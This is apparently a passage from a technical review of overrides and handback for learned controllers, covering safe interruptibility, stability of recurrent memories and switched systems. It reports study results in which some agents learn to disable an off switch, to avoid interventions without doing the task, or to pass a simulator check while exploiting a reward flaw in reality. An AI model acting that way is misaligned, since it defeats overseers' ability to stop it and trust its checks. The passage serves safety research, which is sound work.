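The tests near other aircraft are also relevant to the second view, which returns control once the plant is safe. The fallback controller could take over when another aircraft came within two metres, and it returned control once every aircraft was at least three metres away or six seconds had passed. The standard network still failed 47% of the missions. When the takeover was certain instead of random, the dual-feature network failed 24%, the gated network 29% and the dual-memory network 47%, hardly better than the standard network. Conrad and colleagues suggest that keeping the memories separate prevents the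 flag from affecting what the network stores about the traffic. Some of these failures may have little to do with memory, since long detours can also use up the allowed flight time.

The study leaves out every pair in which either drone crashes during the override or within 15 steps (1.5 seconds) of handback, so that the network isn't blamed for a dangerous position the fallback controller left it in. But this also leaves out the crashes that a return condition most needs to prevent. The drone and an oncoming aircraft approach each other at 2 metres per second and collide when their centres are 0.3 metres apart. If they are 3 metres apart at handback and the network does not turn away, they collide after 1.35 seconds, so the analysis excludes the crash.

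The simulation is two-dimensional, with simplified sensors and traffic. One operator made all the human interruptions and chose them anew on each flight, so the networks did not face the same interruptions. With 40 flights per network, a gap between 65% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance, but another operator might intervene quite differently. Conrad and colleagues also call for more training seeds. Networks with the same design can perform differently when trained from different random starting values, which may explain some of the differences between the three designs.

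### Agents that learn from being interrupted

The mask covers only the overridden steps. An action just before an override still receives credit or blame for what happens afterwards, including rewards from the fallback controller's actions. This did little harm in the drone's training because the overrides came at random times, so the network could not cause or prevent them. With a fallback controller that reacts to danger, the network could learn to fly in ways that make an override more or less likely.

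Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors to keep it dry. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the person unintentionally teaches the robot to stay indoors and neglect the more important job.

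This problem differs from the drone's because the robot would work perfectly well after a single override. Only the policy it learns from many overrides is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible when it eventually learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together, where interrupting one car can distort what another car learns about the road.

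Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Many algorithms keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and γ the discount per step:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

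Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action executed next

Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, even if a person is about to stop it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so if a person stops a robot whenever it goes out in the rain, the estimated value of going out falls.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with an example that has two states and a discount of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, always choosing the 1 has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the first plan is worth at most

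1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still chooses the 1. An altered version called Safe Sarsa fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the target, instead of the action that the interruption forced.

The proofs require a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The drone meets neither condition. Interruptions must also sometimes fail, though less and less often, so that the agent can explore. One schedule that satisfies the theorem makes them fail with probability 1/log(t) at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. That failure rate is harmless in a simulator, but few people would accept it in an emergency stop.

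### Which learning rules adapt to overrides

Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions, including damage to its motors. The modification can depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current action. They compare Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out complete policies and favours those with the highest total reward. Virtual Sarsa uses the same target as Safe Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action.

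Two of their tests are small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first takes a detour to disable its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
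| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No rule handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly. An agent that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone but doesn't avoid the whisky. If the designer treats the drunken moves as part of the environment and only the supervisor's stops as overrides, Q-learning also avoids the whisky.

A third test resembles the rehearsals of the third view. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulator, and in either place it can exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task properly. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there.

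The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Its agent learned to choose the simulator, where nobody checked, and exploited the flaw there. The agent trained with the evolution strategy did the task properly in the simulator and exploited the flaw in reality. This passed the check and earned the highest reward, about 2.7 per episode, compared with 1.8 for doing the task properly in both places.

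A rehearsal before handback can fail in the same way if the agent was rewarded in training for passing rehearsals and can tell the simulator from reality. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa here, although these algorithms receive less reward, because the supervisor can see from the failed check that something is wrong with the reward.

Neither paper settles the question for PPO, a policy-gradient method. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a separate problem. It behaved unlike the other four algorithms, and they could not yet characterise what it learns.

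### Adapting without becoming dependent

Many designers want the agent to adapt to being overridden. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned safety filter corrects an agent's unsafe commands. When training left out the effect of these corrections, the agent earned less reward with the filter in place and was also slightly less safe.

An agent trained with overrides may come to rely on them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with different kinds of override or none, using ten random seeds for each setting. They tested every agent with and without the override to check for dependence, and concluded that training with overrides always carries this risk. For instance, if a supervisor always keeps a car on the road during training, the car may not learn to steer away from the edge, and would soon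 need the supervisor again after handback.

Another approach, RLIF, described by Lin and colleagues, gives the agent a negative reward each time a human starts to intervene, so it can learn even from a person whose corrections are poor. But *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that an agent can avoid interventions without doing its task. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned never to approach the ground, so it avoided every intervention but never landed.

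How well the penalty works depends on how much the interventions reveal. If the supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids every intervention. If the supervisor prevents just one particular mistake, a great many policies do, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, and choose the new policy π to maximise the discounted sum of

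−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π, π₀)

φ is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy differs from the old one, and ω sets the balance between them. The craft then learns to land, because the old policy was already attempting to land it. But every intervention in training is an emergency stop that ends the episode, so the agent gets no practice at continuing afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers let people redirect an AI agent partway through a task without ending the task, using an override mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with. This prevents the agent from blocking an override, but the agent can still learn to avoid situations in which somebody would use the mechanism, as the warehouse robot does.

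An agent that ignores future interruptions has no such motive, but it also has no reason to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist the shutdown, but it should leave its work in a state that is easy to resume. They expect this may need a completely different solution, because safe interruptibility makes the agent act as if the shutdown will never come. A warehouse robot trained that way might start carrying a box across the yard a minute before the shutdown.

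## Can an agent's hidden memory be corrected from outside?

Training with interruptions is no use to an operator who receives a finished network and has to deal with whatever memory an override leaves in it. The formulas that set an oven controller's integral don't help either, because nobody knows what each number in a network's memory should be. Four remedies leave the network's weights alone:

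| Remedy | What the operator does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Washout | Runs the agent on live observations until the old memory has faded | A network whose memory fades, and time |
| Replay | Starts a fresh copy of the agent and runs it through a recording of recent observations | A good recording, and a computer faster than real time |
| Reset | Restores a known memory, such as an empty one | An agent that works well from that memory |
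| Estimation | Calculates the memory from the agent's inputs and outputs | A model of the agent, and outputs that reveal the memory |

### Waiting for the old memory to fade

Suppose two copies of a network start with different memories and receive the same observations. The network is contracting if every step multiplies the difference between the memories by at most ρ, for some fixed ρ below 1. After n steps, at most ρⁿ of the difference remains. With ρ = 0.9, at most 1% remains after 44 steps, which take 4.4 seconds if the network acts ten times a second. A copy that starts with the wrong memory therefore ends up with almost the same memory as a copy that starts with the right one, so nobody has to know the right memory to correct the wrong one.

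Not every network is contracting. Take a memory of a single number that follows

z_t = tanh(w · z_{t−1} + o_t)

where o_t is the observation and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if w lies between −1 and 1, two memories move closer by at least the factor |w| at each step. But with w = 2 and no input, the memory has two stable resting values, about 0.96 and −0.96. A copy that starts at 0.5 moves to the upper value and a copy that starts at −0.5 moves to the lower one, and they stay apart however long the operator waits. A designer may want this behaviour, because such a network can remember indefinitely whether a robot has already picked up a box.

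Control theorists usually work with a more general property, incremental input-to-state stability. For two memories s₁ and s₂ that receive input sequences x₁ and x₂, it requires

‖s₁(t) − s₂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s₁(0) − s₂(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x₁ − x₂‖ so far)

The function β falls to zero over time, so the starting memory eventually stops mattering. The function γ is zero when the inputs are equal and grows with the difference between them.

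Washout also removes information the agent needs. If two drones saw their destination in different directions four seconds ago and have received identical observations since, their memories differ only because of that old reading. With ρ = 0.9, 1.5% of the difference remains after 40 steps. Conrad and colleagues' drone goes four seconds without a reading of its destination, so a network that contracted this fast would have lost almost all information about the direction while the drone still needed it. Their network retains information for longer. Estimates of where the drone and the nearest aircraft had been three seconds earlier still scored 0.55 to 0.64, although much of a drone's earlier position can also be inferred from its present one.

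### Stability certificates for networks

An engineer can sometimes prove from the weights alone that a network's memory will fade. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) lists sufficient conditions for several common architectures, and *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) derives one for a broad class of them.

For the LSTM, the type of network that flies the drone, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, build a two-by-two matrix for each layer:

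A = [[f̄, α], [ō · f̄, α · ō + ¼ · tanh(c̄) · ‖U_o‖]]

Here f̄, ō and c̄ are upper limits on the forget gate, the output gate and the cell, α bounds the influence of the previous output on the cell, and U_o contains the weights from the previous output to the output gate. The spectral radius of A is the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks or enlarges a vector. The network passes if this radius is below 1 for every layer.

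The limits depend on one another. At each step the cell keeps at most a share f̄ of its contents and adds at most b, so it can never grow beyond b/(1 − f̄). Limiting the cell also limits the network's output, which feeds back into the gates and lowers their limits. Yoshihara and colleagues repeat this calculation, and the test gets easier to pass each time.

A long memory also limits the rate the test can certify. The matrix has no negative entries, so its spectral radius is at least f̄. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, the test cannot certify a rate better than 0.99 per step. At that rate, decay to 1% takes 459 steps, or 46 seconds for the drone, which is longer than it could wait on many of its flights.

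Earlier certificates guaranteed that an LSTM would recover from a disturbance, but did not limit how long recovery would take. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps, once the inputs are normal again, until the output stays within a chosen distance of what it would have been without the disturbance. They derive an upper bound on this time that depends on the weights and not on the data, so it covers every disturbance within the permitted range of inputs. A training program can use the bound to trade some accuracy for faster recovery. They have tried this only on simple models.

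These bounds assume the worst case at every stage, which is why *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) criticises the existing conditions for gated networks as conservative. A network that fails the test may still forget a disturbance quickly in practice. Another approach is to restrict the architecture so that no test is needed. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses recurrent equilibrium networks, whose equations keep them contracting whatever values their free parameters take in training.

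### When the agent's actions change its observations

All these certificates compare networks that receive the same inputs. After handback, a network with a wrong memory takes different actions and therefore receives different observations. A toy case shows how much this can matter. Let m be the error in the memory and p the error in the plant, such as a drone's distance from its proper course:

m_next = 0.8m + 0.1p

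p_next = 0.1m + 0.9p

If a correct copy of the network receives the same observations, p does not affect the comparison, and m shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, falling to 1% in 21 steps. In the closed loop, the two equations are coupled. The matrix [[0.8, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]] has eigenvalues of about 0.738 and 0.962, and the larger one determines how fast an error shrinks in the long run. At that rate, an error takes about 118 steps to fall to 1%. At ten steps a second, that is nearly 12 seconds instead of about two.

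Errors shrink more slowly in the loop than in either part alone, since the plant error by itself would fall to 1% in 44 steps. Even if only the memory is wrong at handback, its error takes 86 steps to fall to 1%, because some of it passes into the plant and back into the memory. Raising the two 0.1s to 0.15 increases the larger eigenvalue to 1.008, so the errors grow without limit, even though the network by itself would still pass a stability test with ρ = 0.8.

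This is a reason to let the agent's memory fade before handback. While the fallback controller is in charge, the agent's proposals don't affect what it observes, so its memory fades at the faster rate. Conrad and colleagues found the same pattern in their drones' memories. But waiting prolongs the override, and longer overrides did more harm in their tests.

Some researchers try to guarantee convergence for the whole loop. *React to Surprises* (2025) combines robust networks with a classical design in which the network responds to the difference between what the sensors measure and what a model predicted. A contracting network of this kind always produces a contracting loop if the plant is linear, even when the controller observes only part of its state, or if the plant is nonlinear and the controller observes the plant's full state. If the plant is nonlinear and only partly observed, the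 loop stays stable, but outside disturbances can prevent two runs that start differently from converging. A real drone that detects three of ten aircraft and flies through gusts would be in this situation.

Training can also aim for a contracting loop directly. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a four-legged robot's policy together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance between states under which neighbouring paths converge. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) rewards a policy for small tracking errors measured with such a metric. It proves that the optimal policy makes the loop incrementally stable, provided that at least one contracting policy exists. Training usually only approximates the optimal policy, so the theorem does not certify the trained network.

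### Replaying the recorded history

A program can start a copy of the network with an empty memory and run it through the last minute of observations. At ten observations a second and one millisecond per step, this takes 0.6 seconds. Six new observations arrive in the meantime, and the copy can process those almost at once.

If the original network received the same observations from the same starting memory, replaying them only reproduces the memory it already has. Replay helps only when the recording is better than what the network received live, for instance because the network was switched off during the override or some measurements arrived late. When the drone's destination becomes visible again after four seconds, a program that has tracked the drone's movements can calculate the direction to the destination throughout the gap and add it to the recording.

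Recordings seldom go back to the beginning, so the program also needs a memory to start from. Researchers met this problem in training. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, presented the game-playing agent R2D2 in 2019. It learns from short stretches of old games, and its memory at the start of a stretch depends on everything that came before. They studied two ways of recovering it:

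- With a stored state, the program saves the network's memory along with the observations and loads it again later.
- With burn-in, the program first runs the network through some earlier observations without learning from them, so that an incorrect starting memory can fade.

The two methods also work together, with the burn-in starting from the saved memory. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games, but that improvement came from the whole agent, not just from how it handles memory.

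*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) explains that a stored state goes stale when the network's weights change, because the new network would have produced a different state from the same history. Phan et al. and Damare et al. retrain their agents during an override. If those agents had memories, a snapshot from before the takeover would have been computed with the old weights, so the program would have to run the new network through a burn-in before handing back control.

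The right length of burn-in depends on how fast the network forgets. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses a much longer burn-in and shorter learning stretches than R2D2, and reports good performance. It is less clear how much staleness matters for agents that learn only from recent experience, such as the drone, which is trained with PPO. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) reports results that differ from earlier studies and suggests that staleness may affect such agents less.

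### Resetting to a known state

Resetting the agent's memory to empty is easy, and agents normally start an episode that way, but it made collisions more frequent in Conrad and colleagues' tests. Restoring a snapshot from just before the takeover keeps the earlier history but omits what happened during the override. The drone observes the direction to its destination relative to its own heading, so if a two-second override turned the drone by 120 degrees, a direction stored in the snapshot would be wrong by about 120 degrees.

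*REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) uses resets on a real drone with a soft frame that survives flying into walls. After an impact, a small recurrent network takes over, stabilises the drone and gives control to a conventional autopilot. This is the reverse of handback to a learned agent, because the learned controller is the emergency controller. The internal state that needs correcting belongs to the autopilot's estimator, which keeps a running estimate of position and velocity.

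Waiting doesn't correct this estimator quickly enough. It rejects any measurement too far from its own prediction, to guard against sensor glitches. A wall impact at 5 metres per second reverses the drone's velocity within hundredths of a second, so the true measurements look like glitches. In one trial with the ordinary autopilot, the drone was bouncing backwards at more than 4 metres per second while the estimated velocity stayed near zero. The estimator rejected the measurements for at least a second in every 5-metre-per-second trial with this autopilot. In the two trials where it accepted measurements of the reversal, its estimate was still wrong 1.5 seconds after the impact.

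REFLEX deals with this in three stages:

1. When it takes over, the program empties the network's memory. The network then levels the drone using acceleration, rotation rates and the direction of gravity, without any estimate of position or velocity.
2. After 0.3 seconds, the program overwrites the estimator's position, height and velocity with outside measurements, which came from a motion-capture system in the experiments.
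3. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the takeover, the program returns control to the autopilot once the drone is nearly level, is rotating slowly, and has a velocity estimate that agrees with incoming measurements. All of this must hold for a tenth of a second without a break.

If the time runs out first, the program requests a preselected fallback mode, even though the estimate has not passed the check.

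With REFLEX, the drone recovered from 19 of 22 impacts at 5 metres per second, compared with 1 of 14 for the ordinary autopilot. At 3 metres per second the difference was small, with 9 of 11 recoveries for REFLEX and 10 of 15 for the autopilot. REFLEX's last 15 recoveries at the higher speed came in a row during one flight, so only four of its first seven attempts succeeded.

All three failures at 5 metres per second happened after the drone passed the check and the autopilot regained control. In one, the velocity estimate was accurate to within 0.3 metres per second at handback, but the estimator was already rejecting measurements again, and the estimate later pointed in the wrong direction. The check allows this because it tolerates 2.5 times as much disagreement as the estimator does before rejecting a measurement. In another, the autopilot switched to a second estimator with a similar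 error and flew back towards the wall. In the third, the estimator indicated a slight descent while the drone was climbing at 2.5 metres per second. Hermeler and colleagues conclude that monitoring should continue after handback and should check vertical motion separately.

The experiment compares the complete system with an autopilot that has none of its parts, so it doesn't show how much the network and the estimator reset each contributed. It also relies on motion capture, which a drone in a forest or a collapsed building would not have.

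Emptying the network's memory probably did little harm because its task is short, its inputs show tilt and rotation directly, and most of its training episodes began in positions and motions recorded after real collisions. The estimator was easy to correct because its velocity is a physical quantity that another sensor can measure, which gives the program a value to write. A designer could make a recurrent agent easier to correct in the same way by keeping the most important information outside the network. For example, an ordinary estimator could track the direction of the drone's destination and supply it as an input at every step. A program could then reset and check that estimate before handback, and the agent would depend less on the network's memory.

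### Estimating the memory from outside

If an operator cannot read the memory, a program might infer it from the agent's behaviour. A system is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs determines its internal state. For a linear controller with n stored numbers, output matrix C and update matrix A, this holds when n of the rows of C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent.

The earlier controller has a slow part of −15 and a fast part of 20, so its command is 5. If the slow part stays constant and the fast part halves at each step, the next command is −15 + 10 = −5. The command dropped by 10, which is half of the fast part, so the fast part was 20 and the slow part was 5 − 20 = −15. Two outputs are therefore enough to find both numbers, but the single step in Grapentin and colleagues' wind-turbine rule would not be.

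If both parts faded at the same rate, no number of outputs would be enough to tell them apart, but this would be harmless because only their sum would affect the command. In a linear controller, any part of the state that cannot be inferred from the outputs also has no effect on later commands.

A nonlinear network offers no such assurance. Suppose a drone's network avoids any aircraft that is close and otherwise flies in the direction it has stored for its destination. During an override near another aircraft, two copies of the network with opposite stored directions would propose the same avoiding turn, so a program watching their proposals could not tell them apart. Once the aircraft had gone and the network was back in control, one copy would fly toward the destination and the other away from it. Watching for longer doesn't help while the other aircraft stays close, because the copies'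 proposals differ only when no aircraft is close.

Testing a copy of the agent could reveal the direction stored in its memory. The program would duplicate the agent and its memory, show the duplicate an empty sky, and record which way it turns. The real agent would be unaffected. The program must be able to copy the memory, but nobody has to understand it. Someone does have to think of the right test, and a network may have stored many things that matter only in rare situations. If the direction is wrong, the operator still has to correct it. The simplest way is to give the agent a true reading and repeat the test on a new copy.

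### Actions the agent did not choose

Even a network with perfect washout can have the wrong memory when an override ends. Copies of the network that receive the same inputs end up with the same memory, whatever memory they started with, but that memory may encode the inputs incorrectly. One likely error is about which controller chose the recent actions.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this problem for sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series of actions and observations. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. The model then has to act without information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. In every recording where the expert opened box 1, the prize was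 there, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards. A model that treats the action as evidence calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor describes how an informed expert would have chosen. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the action carries no information about θ and the factor has to go:

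P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action imposed on the situation from outside. The model may still learn from the consequences of its action through the last factor.

The error can persist even when the consequences are clearly visible. In another example, a model imitates an expert at a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3, but combined with the factor of 6 it doubles them, so the model grows more confident in an arm each time it loses. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, this model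 settled on a wrong arm. A model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

An override also creates the opposite risk. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be on the drone's left or right. The drone cannot see it, but a pilot can, and turns the drone away from it nine times out of ten. When the pilot turns left, the chance that the aircraft is on the right rises to 90%. The pilot's turn is therefore evidence of where the aircraft is, and a network that mistakes the turn for its own will ignore that evidence. The network's rejected proposal gives no information about the aircraft's position.

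An agent's input therefore needs to include which action was carried out and whether the agent chose it. Conrad and colleagues' improved networks receive both. Ideally the input would also identify which controller acted. A turn by the antagonistic controller, which steers towards the nearest aircraft, implies the opposite about where traffic is from a turn by the pilot, and a controller that holds its heading gives no information about traffic. The override flag is the same in all three cases because Conrad and colleagues assume that a network in service may not be told who intervened or why.

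Self-delusion is most serious for agents that imitate recorded experts and can observe only part of their surroundings. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally avoids the problem because it treats the agent's actions as choices, not as evidence. They also expect little harm where the observations already reveal what the expert knew. If the drone could see every aircraft itself, it would have nothing to learn from the pilot's turn.

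Ortega and colleagues propose training imitators in a way that avoids the problem. The agent first estimates how likely the expert is to take each action, then chooses and carries out its own. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the training program penalises the agent if it gave that action a low probability. The agent's own action goes into its memory, so it learns what follows from choices made without knowing what the expert knows. An expert has to be available throughout training, because a recording cannot show what would have happened after a different action. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

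For handback, an agent would have to train with both its own actions and actions imposed on it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action the agent chooses and the same action imposed by intervention as two entirely different symbols. Three successive choices between left and right then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, because each choice may be the agent's or somebody else's. An agent trained only on its own choices has seen only 8 of these histories, and adding an override flag at handback will not train it on the other 56.

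## Does repeated switching do harm?

Researchers disagree about how much damage a poor return condition can do. Phan and colleagues think it only reduces performance, because the fallback controller can always take over again. SOTER's safety proof supports this view, since it holds no matter how often control switches. Specialists in switched systems, which alternate between several sets of equations, think the switching itself can be dangerous. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, warn that rapid switching can make a plant's state grow without limit even if every controller is stable on its own.

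### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Suppose a process has two errors, x and y, in scaled units. With the agent in control, they follow

dx/dt = −0.1x + y

dy/dt = −4x − 0.1y

and with the fallback controller in control, they follow

dx/dt = −0.1x + 4y

dy/dt = −x − 0.1y

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero. On a graph of x against y, the state spirals inwards, circling once every 3.14 seconds and getting 27% closer to zero on each turn. The agent's spiral is twice as tall as it is wide, while the fallback controller's is twice as wide as it is tall.

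Now let control change hands every quarter turn, or 0.785 seconds, starting with the agent at x = 1 and y = 0:

| Time | Controller until then | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.79 s | Agent | 0 | −1.85 |
| 1.57 s | Fallback | −3.42 | 0 |
| 2.36 s | Agent | 0 | 6.32 |
| 3.14 s | Fallback | 11.69 | 0 |

The error grows almost twelvefold in about three seconds. Each controller carries the state along the long side of its own spiral, then the other takes over and does the same. A decision module would produce this pattern if it gave control to the agent when x and y had opposite signs and to the fallback controller when they had the same sign.

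The example follows one Branicky published in 1998, but with less extreme numbers. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* uses a similar rule to show that some patterns of switching between two stable systems can cause instability, so no method can guarantee stability for that pair under every pattern.

The harm depends on the timing of the switches as well as their number. If the fallback controller runs first from the same starting point, x shrinks from 1 to 0.21 in two quarter turns. Switching every half turn is harmless. Extremely fast switching is also harmless, because the process then behaves as if it were run by a single stable controller, the average of the two. But switching every 5.5 seconds makes the errors grow by 15% per switch if the switches happen at the wrong points of the spiral.

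An engineer therefore cannot show that switching is safe by simulating one switching pattern, and testing every periodic pattern may not be enough either. For a linear process with two state variables, it is enough to test constant control and certain simple periodic patterns. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that larger systems, however, can settle under every periodic pattern without being stable under arbitrary switching.

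### How long to wait between switches

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, a conference paper from 1999, prove that switching between stable linear controllers is harmless if it is slow enough on average. Their argument uses a Lyapunov function for each controller, an energy-like quantity that falls steadily while that controller is in charge. For the two-error process, suitable functions are

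V_agent = 4x² + y²

V_fallback = x² + 4y²

V_agent and V_fallback each fall at a rate of λ = 0.2 per second under their own controllers. At a switch, the value can jump because the calculation changes from one function to the other. V_fallback is four times V_agent when x is zero, and V_agent is four times V_fallback when y is zero. Neither function is ever more than μ = 4 times the other.

Over t seconds with N switches, the energy therefore satisfies

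V(t) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−λt) · V(0)

If the controllers switch once every τ seconds on average, N is about t/τ, and the bound becomes

V(t) ≤ e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t) · V(0)

This shrinks only if ln μ/τ is less than λ, so the average time between switches must satisfy

τ > ln μ/λ = 1.386/0.2 = 6.9 seconds

The bound is close to the true limit for this process, since a 5.5-second rhythm can still make the errors grow.

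Hespanha and Morse also allow short bursts of switching, as long as any period of length t contains at most N₀ + t/τ switches, where N₀ is the chatter bound. Over long periods, this limits switching to an average of about one switch every τ seconds. The process eventually settles whatever the value of N₀, but a burst can first multiply the energy bound by μ to the power N₀. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, that is a factor of 64.

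A fixed minimum is stricter than an average because it rules out such bursts. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a waiting time is long enough as a fixed minimum but too short as an average. In the two-error process, the errors shrink if each controller always stays in charge for 6.28 seconds, or two full turns. But if the agent has control for 0.785 seconds and the fallback controller for 11.78, the errors grow by 14% per cycle, even though the average is the same.

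The formula also assumes that the energy starts to fall immediately after each switch. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems*, consider plants that change mode while the old controller stays active for up to τ_d seconds. During this delay the energy may grow at a rate β, and afterwards it falls at a rate α. Over a long period, their inequality requires an average time between switches of more than

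(ln μ + (α + β) · τ_d)/α

The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that performs badly for its first two seconds while its memory recovers. With α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and μ = 4, the required average time between switches rises from 6.9 to 11.9 seconds. Liu and colleagues also filter the command to smooth out bumps, but they still need the waiting time because a smooth command doesn't stop one controller from undoing the other's progress.

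### What the remedies cost

Making every controller wait before the next switch would also delay takeovers by the fallback controller. Hespanha and Morse note that a fixed dwell time can be disastrous in a nonlinear system, because the state may become infinite in finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and follows dz/dt = z² becomes infinite after one second, so a two-second wait would be too long. Takeovers have to be immediate, so only the fallback controller can have a minimum hold time.

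The agent might lose control almost immediately after each handback, so the hold must be long enough to make up for two switches per cycle. It must exceed 2 · ln μ/λ, which is 13.9 seconds in the example. With a hold of that length, the agent has control 68% of the time if it runs for 30 seconds on average between takeovers, but only 26% if it runs for 5 seconds. The path-tracking robot lost most of its agent's benefit this way. A long hold can also harm a recurrent agent directly, as in Conrad and colleagues' tests.

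With hysteresis, the fallback controller keeps control until the plant has recovered enough, rather than for a fixed time. Suppose it takes over when V_fallback reaches 100 and returns control when V_fallback has dropped to 6.25. The ratio between these thresholds is 16, which is μ² for μ = 4. If the agent is stable and nothing disturbs the process, V_agent is at most 4 × 6.25 = 25 at handback and can only fall afterward. V_fallback then stays below 4 × 25 = 100, so the agent never triggers another takeover.

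The fallback controller also takes 13.9 seconds to reduce the energy by a factor of 16, but hysteresis automatically extends the wait if a disturbance slows the recovery. With hysteresis, however, the wait may never end. If steady wind keeps V_fallback around 10, the agent never regains control, even though it might cope well with the wind. The braking rover's two thresholds involve the same trade-off.

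Hysteresis can also compare the controllers' records. Hespanha and Morse study a supervisor that has m candidate models of an unknown plant and a controller for each. It scores every model by its squared prediction errors, with old errors fading at a rate set by f, and changes controller only when the current score is at least 1 + h times the best one. In the long run, the average time between switches is at least

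ln(1 + h)/(2 · f · m)

With two models, f = 0.05 per second and h = 3, this is 6.9 seconds. However, the supervisor may then keep a controller whose model scores almost four times worse than the best. Earlier analyses relied on switching eventually stopping, which is unlikely with noisy measurements. Hespanha and Morse's proof allows switching to continue indefinitely, but their simplified version assumes that one of the models is exactly right.

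Requiring several favourable checks in a row has a much smaller downside, but also a smaller benefit. AutoIntervene, for example, requires two consecutive acceptances, which come far too close together to give a plant time to settle.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of returns. Once the fallback controller takes over after the last permitted return, it keeps control and the process settles. But three returns, each followed by a takeover, make six switches, which could first multiply the energy bound by 4⁶ = 4,096. Harmless takeovers every few hours also use up the limit just as three failures in a minute do. A budget that refills over time, as in Hespanha and Morse's rule, avoids this.

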